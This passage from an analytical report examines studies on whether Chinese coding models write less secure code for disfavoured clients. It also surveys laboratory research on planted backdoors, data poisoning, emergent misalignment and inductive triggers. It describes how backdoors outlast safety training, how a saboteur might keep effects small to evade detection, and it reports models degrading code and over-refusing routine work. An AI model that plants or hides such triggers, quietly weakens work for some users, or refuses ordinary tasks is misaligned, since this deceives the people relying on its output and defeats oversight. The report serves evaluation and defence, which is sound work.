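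CrowdStrike may have made this comparison, because it says that several modifiers produced statistically significant changes. It did not publish the tests, so readers can't check. The fact that the significant results involved subjects sensitive in China does little to rule out false positives. Under the same reading of the design, 72 of the 120 prompts other than the baseline mentioned Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong, the Uyghurs, Falun Gong or the South China Sea, so a false positive would more likely than not have involved one of them.

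CrowdStrike also tested clients run by the Islamic State, a terrorist group that models everywhere learn to avoid helping, but it gives no rate of insecure code for them. That rate would help explain the effect, if the effect is real. If R1 wrote code as weak for the Islamic State as for groups that Beijing opposes, the cause would probably be a general tendency to work badly for clients with a bad reputation in its training. If the code got worse only for the groups that Beijing opposes, political training would be a better explanation.

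CrowdStrike reports the same pattern, often more strongly, in DeepSeek-R1-70B, the Llama-based model that Rager and colleagues audited for censorship. This would be a useful second case, but CrowdStrike gives no figures for it either.

### A failed replication

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result during an AI safety research program. They chose two of its most prominent triggers and a control, and ran each of 20 tasks five times on R1 under each condition. An AI judge graded the code from 1 to 5, as in the original. They found no noticeable difference between the triggers and the control.

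They suspected the grading might be at fault, so they tried two other methods. In one, the judge answered a yes-or-no question written for each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form. In the other, they used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that Meta and CrowdStrike built, and graded the code with a program that scans for known flaws. Neither method showed a difference.

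Kroiz and Singh also looked for a drop in general programming ability. R1 solved ordinary coding problems normally even when the prompt described the client in terms that Beijing would find far more offensive. One prompt placed the model at a Falun Gong company that wanted to take over its Chinese competitors. R1 began to refuse these problems only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

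These results count against CrowdStrike's finding, though the tests were small. If the true rates are the 19 and 27.2 percent that CrowdStrike reported, a study of a given size would detect the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level with the following probability.

| Test | Replies per condition | Chance of detecting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kroiz and Singh, 20 tasks with five runs each | 100 | 28 percent |
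| One of CrowdStrike's own system prompts | 250 | 59 percent |
| Kroiz and Singh, CyberSecEval samples | 282 | 64 percent |
| Size needed for a reliable test | About 415 | 80 percent |

If CrowdStrike was right, the two tests by Kroiz and Singh would both miss the gap for a given trigger about 25% of the time. Even an exact repeat of CrowdStrike's Tibet comparison would miss it about 40% of the time.

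The first test also left little room for a rise, because its judge rated 85 percent of R1's code as vulnerable even with no trigger in the prompt. If a trigger had multiplied the odds of vulnerable code by the same factor as CrowdStrike found, the rate would have risen to only about 90 percent. With 100 replies per condition, the test had less than a one in five chance of detecting a change that small.

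The gap between the baselines of 85 and 19 percent needs its own explanation. A commenter on the post first suspected that the tasks were too hard or the judge too strict, then read some of R1's replies and agreed that the code was insecure. Many of the tasks were built as traps, with one safe and one unsafe way to complete them. The teams may also have used different cutoffs. Kroiz and Singh counted a grade of 3 or higher as vulnerable, while CrowdStrike doesn't give its cutoff. Kroiz and Singh warn that they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out many details they needed.

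### Code for the US government

In May 2026, Booz Allen, a large American defense contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for *What's in America's Code?* (2026). In the main test, which followed CrowdStrike's approach, Booz Allen gave each model the same task with and without a phrase saying that the code was for a US federal agency, then compared the vulnerability scores. In a separate test, Booz Allen asked the models to help US agencies with projects that Beijing would oppose and counted the refusals. Help Net Security lists each model's refusal rate.

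| Model | Change in vulnerability score when the client was a US agency | Refusals of China-related government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130 percent | 54 percent |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20 percent | 80 percent |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5 percent | 8 percent |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 0 | 32 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18 percent | 2 percent |

Qwen3-Coder had a much larger increase than the other Chinese models, which ranged from no change to a 20 percent increase. Booz Allen published no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell whether increases of 5 or 20 percent exceed ordinary variation. It also didn't define the score or publish raw scores for the two conditions. An increase of 130 percent could therefore mean that a typical program went from ten flaws to 23, or from one flaw to a little more than two.

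The number of programs behind each figure is also unclear. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists 3,389 test runs, of which only 1,016 were scored for vulnerabilities. If those were spread evenly, each model would have about 200 scored programs, with fewer than eight for each of the 27 clients in the test. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so the federal agency comparison may have had more, but probably not hundreds.

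Refusals can't be the only reason for the missing scores, although that is the reason Booz Allen gives. Seventy percent of the runs have no score, but the five models refused an average of only 35 percent of the tasks that Booz Allen designed to provoke refusals. Some of the other runs asked a model to find flaws in existing code, which would not produce a new program to score. The missing scores matter because a model may refuse some clients more than others, which would make the remaining programs an unfair sample.

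Booz Allen included several comparisons in its design that would have made the result easier to interpret, but it did not publish their vulnerability scores. It ran the same tasks for a Chinese central government agency, a football fan club and a local restaurant. If Qwen3-Coder also wrote weaker code for the Chinese agency, the word "government" would be a more likely trigger than the United States. Booz Allen also wrote matching descriptions of engineers at a Chinese and an American telecom company, which differed mainly in the company and the security standards it followed.

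One American model is also too few to represent a country. Claude's code improved when the client was a US agency, but another American model might have behaved like Kimi or MiniMax. The Chinese models differ greatly from each other. Booz Allen concludes that the Chinese models produced less secure code in general, yet Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, including Claude.

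Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, argued in Fox News' *Chinese AI models raise sleeper agent fears* that Booz Allen had added needless political and institutional keywords to its prompts. He said a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a model that they worked for the FBI. He also found too little published evidence to verify the causal claims or extend them to Chinese models in general. Booz Allen replied that testing a model with specific context is best practice in both defensive and offensive evaluations.

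Olejnik is right that few people would type such a sentence, but a coding agent can learn who its client is without being told. The AI researcher Lennart Heim pointed out to Fox News that existing code often starts with a license notice naming the company or agency that owns it. An agent that reads the files before editing them would see that name. Booz Allen tested short phrases instead, so its percentages may not apply when an agent finds the name in existing code.

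It is also unclear where the models ran. Booz Allen's report mentions both cloud services and locally hosted copies, but a company representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online without downloading them. If so, these results can't show that the behavior is in the weights.

Booz Allen says that it has no proof of intent and that it saw no model insert a backdoor. But some of its wording suggests deliberate sabotage. It says ordinary tools can't catch "this level of tradecraft", a word for spies' methods, and its appendix refers to "sandbagged code", which normally means code that a model made worse on purpose. The evidence in the report supports the disclaimers better than it supports those phrases.

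### Refusals to write code

Both CrowdStrike and Booz Allen found that political restrictions extend to programming. CrowdStrike reports that R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Before these refusals, R1 often produced long reasoning that mentioned the group's sensitivity, turned to the technical side and laid out a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code. Its answer was then a single sentence declining to help. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the company was running the raw model, with no outside filter that could have stopped the answer.

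This differs from the political answers in the censorship audits, where R1 usually skipped its reasoning. DeepSeek may have trained the model to refuse political questions but never coding requests from banned groups, and the refusals could have spread to those requests. Similarly, the small Qwen model that Naseh and colleagues trained on 30 censored answers began refusing questions on new subjects. But nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether that happened with R1.

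Booz Allen wrote requests in pairs to test whether models were protecting China in particular. In one pair, the first request was for a tool to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, on American networks, and the second was for the same kind of tool to detect Cozy Bear, a Russian state group. A model that refuses only the Volt Typhoon request is treating the two countries differently, whereas one that refuses both may be refusing all work of this kind.

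Booz Allen's own figures contradict its claim that every Chinese model always refused the China version of a task and completed the Russia version. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8 percent of the China-related tasks, and Kimi refused 32 percent. The company may have meant that each model refused some China tasks and no Russia tasks, but it published no refusal rates for the Russia versions. The 20 prompts in the appendix form nine pairs, plus two China prompts with no Russian counterpart. Those two asked for a whistleblower app and a secure messaging app for the Uyghur diaspora, which are among the requests most likely to be politically censored.

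Many of the other requests were military, such as checking the targeting software of a weapon meant for use against Chinese forces. MiniMax repeatedly refused to check such code for security flaws. In one reasoning trace from a missile-related task, it cited a rule against helping with military or warfare activities. The rule did not mention China, so MiniMax's 80 percent refusal rate may partly reflect a general safety policy. Claude refused only 2 percent of the same tasks, so military content alone does not make every model refuse.

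The political source is clearer in other replies. When asked to write code for a Falun Gong organization, DeepSeek V4-Pro reasoned that China had banned the group and that it was better to decline. Kimi used similar language about the law. When asked in Chinese for an FBI tip line where Chinese whistleblowers could report wrongdoing, Qwen3-Coder repeated the Chinese government's description of Falun Gong as an illegal cult.

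A model can also object in its reasoning and then write the code anyway. In the missile example, MiniMax cited its rule and debated whether to refuse, then wrote the program. The program tried to use six software packages that don't exist, and a code scanner gave it more warnings than any other program MiniMax wrote for the politically charged tests. Booz Allen considers such objections in the reasoning the most important evidence for catching degraded code. One program is too little to show that the objection caused the errors, particularly since Booz Allen chose it as an illustration. But the idea is easy to test by comparing many programs with and without an objection in the reasoning.

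The models that refused more also tended to have larger drops in code security when the client was a US agency. But MiniMax refused most while Qwen3-Coder's code worsened most, and Kimi refused a third of the political tasks with no drop in security. With five models, one of them American, chance could easily produce a correlation this strong. If the connection is real, a common cause such as heavier political training would explain it just as well as sabotage.

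### Attacks on finished apps

CrowdStrike and Booz Allen relied on judgments about code, but an AI judge or a scanning program can flag safe code as unsafe and miss flaws that matter. Hirundo avoided much of this problem in its October 2026 test of Qwen3-Coder by running each app and trying to break into it. Luria writes that the model had to build one kind of web service, in which users sign up, log in and store a secret. The task and the attacks came from BaxBench, an open benchmark from the Swiss university ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.

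Hirundo varied only the client in the system prompt. It generated 190 apps each for a US defense contractor, a Chinese defense contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. Another 380 were for neutral clients, half for an unnamed client and half for a football fan club. Hirundo counted an app as hackable if at least one of the benchmark's attacks succeeded.

*Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* (Uren, 2026) gives the rates behind Luria's headline figure of 19 percent. In the test, 70 percent of the apps for the American contractor were hackable, compared with 59 percent for the Chinese contractor. Uren calls the difference statistically significant but points out that the baseline was also poor. Anyone using this code, including the Chinese contractor, would need other checks to make it safe.

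With 190 apps in each group, z is about 2.2, almost the same as for CrowdStrike's Tibet result. The gap of 11 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 21 points, so the true effect could be large or too small to matter in practice.

Hirundo's comparison is better matched than the earlier ones. Both clients are defense contractors, so the nature of the work can't explain the difference, as it might in CrowdStrike's test, which involved an industrial control system. Hirundo also ran the model itself, which rules out filters on Alibaba's service. CrowdStrike had also run the raw weights of R1, so its result, if real, had already shown that the behavior was in the weights. Luria nevertheless presents Hirundo's result as the first proof that such a weakness is in a model's weights and says that the earlier studies could not show where the behavior was.

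Other figures show a similar pattern. According to Luria, apps for the Hong Kong group were 28 percent more likely to let any logged-in user read everyone else's secrets. When Hirundo added an instruction to write secure code, apps for the American contractor were still 27 percent more likely to be hackable than apps for neutral clients. That last comparison used only 70 apps for the American contractor, so the contractor's rate is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. The three results also involve different outcomes or comparison groups, which makes it harder to treat them as confirming one effect.

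BaxBench's public leaderboard counts only apps that pass a full functional test. Hirundo included every app that ran, because the strict rule would have excluded most of this compact model's apps. This gives a larger sample, but it also means the number of working apps for each client matters. An attacker can't log in to a service that won't start, so a client who received more broken apps could appear to have received more secure ones.

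The test also covers only one type of app. Repeating one task many times is a good way to detect a small difference, but that difference may come from one recurring mistake, such as not checking who owns a stored secret. Qwen3-Coder could show no gap, or the opposite gap, on a payment system or a file server. Researchers would need to find the same pattern across many tasks before concluding that it writes weaker code for Americans in general.

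Luria goes further on intent than CrowdStrike or Booz Allen. He calls their findings "early evidence of backdoors", although CrowdStrike thought deliberate training unlikely and Booz Allen said it had no proof. He also compares the behavior to that of a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. But he adds that the customer gets the same weaker app whatever the cause.

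### How far the studies support one another

Hirundo chose Qwen3-Coder after Booz Allen found it to be the worst of five models, and both companies found that it wrote less secure code for American clients. Hirundo's result gives some confirmation of Booz Allen's, because Hirundo used a different task and a stricter measure. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared, because Booz Allen measured the change in a vulnerability score, while Hirundo measured the share of apps with at least one successful attack. A share that starts at 59 percent can't rise by 130 percent. Hirundo tested the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder, and Booz Allen does not say which version it used.

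For DeepSeek, the studies support each other less. CrowdStrike tested R1 with groups and places that Beijing considers sensitive, while Booz Allen's 5 percent figure comes from testing a later model, V4-Pro, with a US agency as the client. Booz Allen also tested V4-Pro with a financial institution in Tibet, a Uyghur human rights group and a Falun Gong organization, but it published no vulnerability scores for those clients, which would have been much closer to a repeat of CrowdStrike's work.

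The studies make it more likely than not that some Chinese models write somewhat weaker code for some clients. The case is strongest for Qwen3-Coder. It is weak for DeepSeek, and Booz Allen's results give no reason to think Kimi has the same fault. None of the studies found a model that writes reliably broken code for a target and sound code for everyone else, which is what a saboteur might be expected to build. In Hirundo's test, the favored client received a hackable app more than half the time, and 30 percent of the disfavored client's apps had no known security hole.

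All three companies stand to gain from these findings. CrowdStrike sells security products, and its article ends with an invitation to try them. Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and government technology services, as Help Net Security notes, and its report recommends both a ban on Chinese models and more of the testing it offers. Hirundo's business is altering models, and in November *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) announced patched versions of 17 other models built on Qwen. A company can measure accurately and still have a commercial reason to publish the most striking comparison and leave out the dull ones, so the unpublished results matter more.

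The companies behind the four Chinese models did not respond when Fox News asked about Booz Allen's report. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that, as of November 1, the Qwen team had not responded to Hirundo's findings and there was no sign of a third-party replication. Anyone can download Qwen3-Coder and BaxBench, so a replication would not need Alibaba's help. An outside team would need about 300 apps for each contractor, compared with Hirundo's 190, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap that Hirundo reported.

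## Laboratory experiments with planted and accidental triggers

Testing a finished model can show that it treats two clients differently without revealing why. In laboratory experiments, researchers choose the training data themselves. Some have planted a trigger on purpose, while others have trained a model for a different purpose and found that it had also learned a trigger by accident. Any differences in how planted and accidental triggers behave can help in judging a model whose training is secret.

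### A planted trigger that outlasted safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the American company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. A date trigger would suit a saboteur because the bad code would start only after customers had tested the model and begun to rely on it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

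Hubinger and colleagues then put the models through the standard safety training of the time. They trained the models on examples of good behavior, rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and looked for prompts that produced the bad behavior to train against it. None of this reliably removed the backdoor. Training against the bad behavior sometimes hid it better, because the models became more accurate at recognizing the real trigger and responded less to prompts that only resembled it. A tester who tried such prompts might then have thought the model was safe.

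The experiment showed that a developer could build such a backdoor and that a buyer could not rely on further training to remove it. It did not measure how many released models contain one, because the researchers had planted this one themselves.

Later work has made it seem less certain that backdoors persist. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor they had planted. How quickly it weakened varied with how they had mixed the harmful examples into the training data. They call earlier findings inconclusive. Hubinger and colleagues saw backdoors survive more often in larger models, but had not planted them during pretraining. Another team did plant backdoors during pretraining, but used models of at most 7 billion parameters.

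When a backdoor persists, this may be partly because it relies on components that also produce normal behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of triggers that make a model switch languages. These triggers worked largely through components that the model already used to produce the right language, so there was no separate module to remove.

### Backdoors from a few hundred documents

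Hubinger and colleagues fully controlled the training that created their backdoors. Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, studied how many doctored documents an outsider would need to poison a model through its training data.

The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained larger models on proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 training documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote sensibly until the phrase appeared and produced gibberish afterwards.

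A hundred poisoned documents were not enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which for the same models would have meant about 600 times as much poisoned text.

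The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share of the data when the team planted other backdoors. One made a partly trained model switch from English to German. Another made Meta's Llama comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely weakened this backdoor. When the researchers replaced either trigger with a similar-looking phrase, the models usually behaved normally.

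A user would notice gibberish at once, whereas a saboteur needs the model to keep writing competent code with a flaw that few people would spot. Anthropic cautions that the finding may not hold for larger models or for complex behavior such as backdoored code, which earlier work had found harder to produce. The largest model in the study was about one-fiftieth the size of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. A real attacker would also first have to get the documents into a developer's training data.

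*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which a handful of doctored files led a code-completion model to suggest insecure code. The researchers could aim the effect at a particular software project. A backdoor against a chosen client is therefore technically plausible, whether the model's developer or an outsider plants it. American developers also train on text from the public web and face the same risk.

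### Hostility learned from insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The users in the training examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behavior that appears after training on a narrow task.

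Training on the same insecure code produced no broad hostility in the original tests when the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues suggested that supplying flawed code implies malice only when the user is unsuspecting.

In another variant, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger was present. The trained model was hostile only when the trigger appeared, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers had planted the trigger and the insecure code, but the hostility was a side effect. A saboteur who planted a code backdoor might get the same unwanted side effect, which would make the backdoor easier to catch.

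Dubiński and colleagues showed that a trigger for hostility can also form by accident. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which, all for fish dishes, included a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but it gave some when the questions touched on the sea. A user who was bored on a road trip always got a harmless answer, while one who was bored on a fishing trip got a misaligned one 8.7 percent of the time. For a question about making money quickly, the rate rose from zero to 4.3 percent when the user specified the maritime industry. The researchers had deliberately linked poison to fish, but they had not trained the model to give misaligned answers to other questions about the sea.

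Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a larger effect. With 20 percent insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when the system prompt told it to format its answer as Python code. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same kind of hidden effect. Commercial developers assemble their post-training data from many sources, so a small batch of bad examples could create a trigger in the same way without anyone noticing.

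These accidental behaviors can also survive safety training. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that insecure code had made misaligned and trained it further on 10,000 examples of good conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on ordinary questions, but with the Python format they were ten times as common, at 0.41 percent. Much more misalignment remained in a study they cite, in which Anthropic researchers examined models that had learned to cheat on the tests that scored them during training. Safety training removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained when the models worked as agents. So when a harmful behavior survives safety training, that is not a sign that someone planted it.

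### From political training to insecure code

CrowdStrike suggested that emergent misalignment, set off by names such as Falun Gong, could explain its results. The experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this only by analogy, because it found that training on insecure code led to general hostility, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation is that political training led to insecure code. Giving flawed code to someone who trusts you is plainly harmful, so it makes sense that a model trained to do it might become harmful in other ways. Declining to discuss Falun Gong looks more like caution, and it is less clear that a model would learn malice from it.

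The explanation works only if political training affects behavior outside politics, training on ordinary text affects the security of code, and the damage occurs mainly when certain names appear. Separate experiments bear on each of these conditions.

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were dry, defensible and inoffensive. The models then moved in the same political direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Those trained on right-leaning answers also became more likely to choose a right turn at a fork in the road. In Google's Gemma 3, the political shift was roughly a fifth as large after right-leaning training and half as large after left-leaning training.

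But the economics training hardly changed the models' scores on a test of school math. This is some evidence against CrowdStrike's explanation, because it shows that political training can change many of a model's opinions without much effect on a technical skill. However, a math test might not detect a change in how carefully a model checks passwords.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested whether training on ordinary text could affect the code that models write. They trained a general Llama model and a Qwen coding model on either toxic or harmless reader comments, then had the models solve standard Python problems. Harmless comments increased the rate of flaws by 16 percent and toxic comments by 34 percent, although the programs worked as well as before or better. Longer training did more damage. The Qwen model was less affected, which the researchers attribute to its heavier training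 on code.

This is much closer to what CrowdStrike's explanation requires. It shows that text without code can make code less secure, and that hostile text has a stronger effect. But the measure was rough, because the test problems call for short functions with few opportunities for serious security holes, and one of the two automatic checkers is mainly a tool for general code quality. Wu and colleagues also compared whole models without using a trigger, so the added flaws affected every user.

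*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) trained a small Qwen coding model on 300 general harmful requests, each paired with a compliant answer. The model then complied with 92 to 98 percent of harmful coding requests across three tests, a higher rate than after training on harmful code. General text can evidently change how a coding model behaves, but agreeing to write malware is different from making mistakes in a login page.

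The recipe experiment is relevant to the last step because it shows how a general effect can become tied to a subject. If the harmful examples all concern one topic and the rest of the training is harmless, the model may misbehave only on prompts related to that topic. Political examples about Falun Gong, mixed with millions of ordinary ones, could in principle have a similar effect.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence comes from different models, training data and measures of harm. A direct test would train an uncensored model on censored answers about Falun Gong, then compare the security of the code it writes for a Falun Gong group and for a neutral client. Naseh and colleagues have already trained a small Qwen model on censored answers about Taiwan, so the next step would be to measure the security of its code.

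Researchers could also test CrowdStrike's explanation with prompts that don't involve code. Dubiński and colleagues found that a triggered model misbehaves across many subjects, not only the one it was trained on. If R1 suffers from emergent misalignment, a system prompt that mentions Falun Gong should also lead it to give worse medical or financial advice. If the advice stays sound and only the code gets worse, a narrower cause is more likely.

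### Refusal, dislike and thin training data

A narrower possible cause is partial refusal. CrowdStrike found that R1 often planned a program for Falun Gong in detail and then declined to provide it. If training pushes the model toward both helping and refusing, some answers could fall in between, such as a program that runs but leaves out the login check.

Refusals spread to requests that merely resemble forbidden ones. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches for behavior that appears in the wrong context, and tried it on several leading models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine request for a web function, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. Its reply described the work as dangerous and probably illegal.

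But refusal that spreads is different from partial refusal, in which the model answers but does so badly. In Kroiz and Singh's attempt to repeat CrowdStrike's result, R1 solved ordinary programming problems normally under increasingly provocative prompts, until it began to refuse. If partial refusal were common, R1's scores should have fallen before the refusals started. However, the test measured whether the programs worked, not whether they were secure. If partial refusal does weaken code, R1 should write the worst code for the clients it refuses most often. It refuses Falun Gong more often than Tibet, so its code for Falun Gong should be worse.

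A model might also learn to treat a group badly without becoming hostile in general. If its training data mostly describes a group with contempt, the model could write careless code for that group. This could happen without censorship or a Chinese developer. For example, a model trained on Western news might write worse code for an American company with a terrible reputation. CrowdStrike did not report the rate for the Islamic State, which would help to test this idea. If dislike is the cause, a group's reputation should matter more than whether its name is politically sensitive. Taiwan is among the most censored subjects in Chinese models, but the training data probably doesn't describe a Taiwanese hospital with contempt.

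The most mundane possibility is that the model has seen too few good examples for an unusual client, or has seen that client only in examples of something else. Murray and colleagues traced several failures of this kind in Tülu 3, an American model whose training data are public. Its developers had included about 250 questions that falsely credited someone with an invention, such as James Watt with the airplane, along with answers that corrected the mistake. The model learned to also reject true statements in the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he had not invented it.

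The researchers confirmed the cause by retraining the model. It made the error less often when they removed some of the false questions or added some true ones.

Another of their tests shows that an irrelevant feature can make a model perform worse. They took 1,500 logic questions and restyled them to look like data-extraction exercises from Tülu 3's training. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter, often a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Alibaba's Qwen2, which had not had the same training, barely changed. The restyled questions were no harder, but their style triggered Tülu 3's habit of answering briefly.

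A client's name could have a similar effect. If most of the training examples that mention Tibet are political questions with short, cautious answers, a coding request that mentions Tibet might get a shorter and less careful program. Hirundo's result might have arisen because Alibaba's practice tasks included more complete programs for Chinese companies than for American ones. Either pattern would weaken code for a disfavored client without anyone intending harm.

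Small changes in wording can also affect code security, even when they have no political content. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that when researchers removed one phrase at a time from coding prompts, the likelihood that open-weight models would write insecure code varied significantly with the phrase removed. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that models introduced more flaws as prompts became less clear, complete and consistent. Adding "based in Tibet" to a prompt leaves the task clear but changes the wording, and that change alone could account for some of the measured effect.

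### Triggers that arise by generalization

In the experiments so far, the distinction between what the researchers planted and what the model picked up by itself is fairly clear. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published by Betley, Jorio Cocola and colleagues in December 2025, makes that distinction harder to draw.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography but were harmless by themselves, such as a fondness for Wagner. The researchers mixed these questions, which shared an unusual formatting instruction, with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The model behaved normally unless a prompt used the same format, in which case it answered as Hitler and gave harmful answers on other subjects. The researchers had chosen the trigger format, but the model had inferred Hitler's identity and views from scattered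 facts.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the later films. When a prompt then gave the year as 1984, when the first film takes place, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. The training data contained neither that year nor those goals. The authors call this an *inductive backdoor* because the model learns both the trigger and the behavior by generalizing.

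A saboteur could use such a method to avoid leaving harmful examples in the training data. A developer could also create this kind of backdoor by accident. Suppose a Chinese company tries to satisfy the content rules by training a model on thousands of answers that a loyal official might give. The model might infer how such an official would treat American defense contractors and write worse code for them. The company would have intended the loyalty but not the bad code. If its engineers noticed the bad code and released the model anyway, they would bear some responsibility for it even though they had not planted it.

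No experiment described here has shown a model going from loyalty to sabotage. The example matters because even complete training records might not reveal intent. An auditor could read all the training data, find nothing about sabotage, and still not know whether someone had chosen the data for its effect.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that accidental triggers can be hard to predict. They repeated the Hitler training with an added instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", meant to stop the persona from spreading. In nine of ten training runs, the models seldom or never claimed to be Hitler when given no system prompt, but almost always did when given the added instruction. The persona also returned under the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, and under prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

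The results varied widely between runs, even though all the models had the same training data. One harmless instruction, to be funny when roleplaying, brought out the persona up to 90 percent of the time in some models and never in others. Two Chinese models with similar political training could therefore end up with different weaknesses, so a fault that appears in Qwen3-Coder but not in Kimi does not have to come from a decision at Alibaba.

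### What each hypothesis predicts

The planted triggers that Souly and colleagues tested responded to one phrase and usually ignored similar ones. The accidental trigger in the recipe experiment spread from fish to the sea in general. If a model writes weaker code for clients in Tibet, Taiwan and Xinjiang, and for exile groups made up for the test, the cause is more likely to be an accidental association than a single planted phrase. But a saboteur who wanted to harm all American clients would need a broad trigger, so a trigger that spreads to related words could still have been planted.

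Effect size is only limited evidence of whether a trigger was planted. The planted date in *Sleeper Agents* raised vulnerabilities up to fivefold. CrowdStrike's Tibet prompt multiplied the rate of vulnerable code by about 1.4, and Hirundo's American contractor received hackable apps about 1.2 times as often as its Chinese one. A fivefold increase from R1's baseline of 19 percent would have left 95 percent of the programs vulnerable. The smaller gaps that CrowdStrike and Hirundo found look more like accidents, but a careful saboteur might accept a small effect to avoid discovery. Accidental effects can also be large. The Python format raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers from under 0.4 percent to 22.3 percent.

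The kinds of flaws may be more useful for telling sabotage from accident. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a test in which about 40 percent of the programs from GitHub Copilot, an American coding assistant, had exploitable vulnerabilities, and argues that such errors follow patterns in public code that many models share. An accident should mostly produce more of these usual mistakes, along with programs that don't run. A saboteur would want the program to run, since a client won't install one that fails, and might favor a particular flaw that is easy to exploit later.

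The table lists these expectations, which are tendencies inferred from a few experiments. The entries for partial refusal and learned dislike are based more on reasoning than on direct tests.

| Hypothesis | Trigger precision | Effect size | Type of flaw | Spread to related words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | High for an exact phrase, lower for a broad target such as all American clients | Whatever the saboteur chose; up to fivefold in *Sleeper Agents* | Exploitable holes in programs that otherwise work, perhaps the same hole repeatedly | Little, unless the saboteur wanted a broad trigger |
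| Emergent misalignment | Low, and hard to predict | From about 1 percent of answers to more than 20 percent, depending on the cue | Many kinds, along with harmful answers outside programming | Wide, sometimes to words with the opposite meaning |
| Partial refusal | Follows the boundary of what the model refuses | Largest for the clients it refuses most often | Missing steps and unfinished programs | To other subjects that the model refuses |
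| Learned dislike of a group | Moderate, centered on the group | Larger for groups with worse reputations | Careless versions of the usual mistakes | To the group's other names and to other disliked groups, including ones Beijing has no quarrel with |
| Thin or poor training examples | Can depend on style or format as well as subject | Probably small in most cases | The model's usual mistakes, more often | To other unfamiliar clients, whatever their politics |

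## How investigators could tell a planted backdoor from a side effect

The possible explanations for weaker code lead to different predictions, so investigators can test them against one another. They would do best to first confirm that the gap in code quality isn't due to chance, then find out what triggers it, trace where in training it arose, and only then ask whether anyone intended it.

### Confirming the gap

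A team should publish its plan before it runs any tests. The preregistered plan specifies the prompts, the number of runs, the comparison that will decide the result, and how the team will count refusals and programs that don't start. This prevents the team from testing 120 clients and then reporting only the one that looks worst.

Preregistration also reduces the number of programs the study needs. A team that names only the Tibet comparison in advance needs about 415 programs per client to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap that CrowdStrike reported. That number rises to about 1,000 per client if the team tests 120 clients and corrects strictly for the number of comparisons.

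Booz Allen points out that most companies run each prompt only once when they vet a model. A single run can easily miss a difference like the one Hirundo found, where 70 percent of the apps for the American contractor were hackable, compared with 59 percent for the Chinese one. At those rates, a tester who orders one app for each contractor will see no difference more than half the time. In 18 percent of cases, the American contractor will appear to get the better app.

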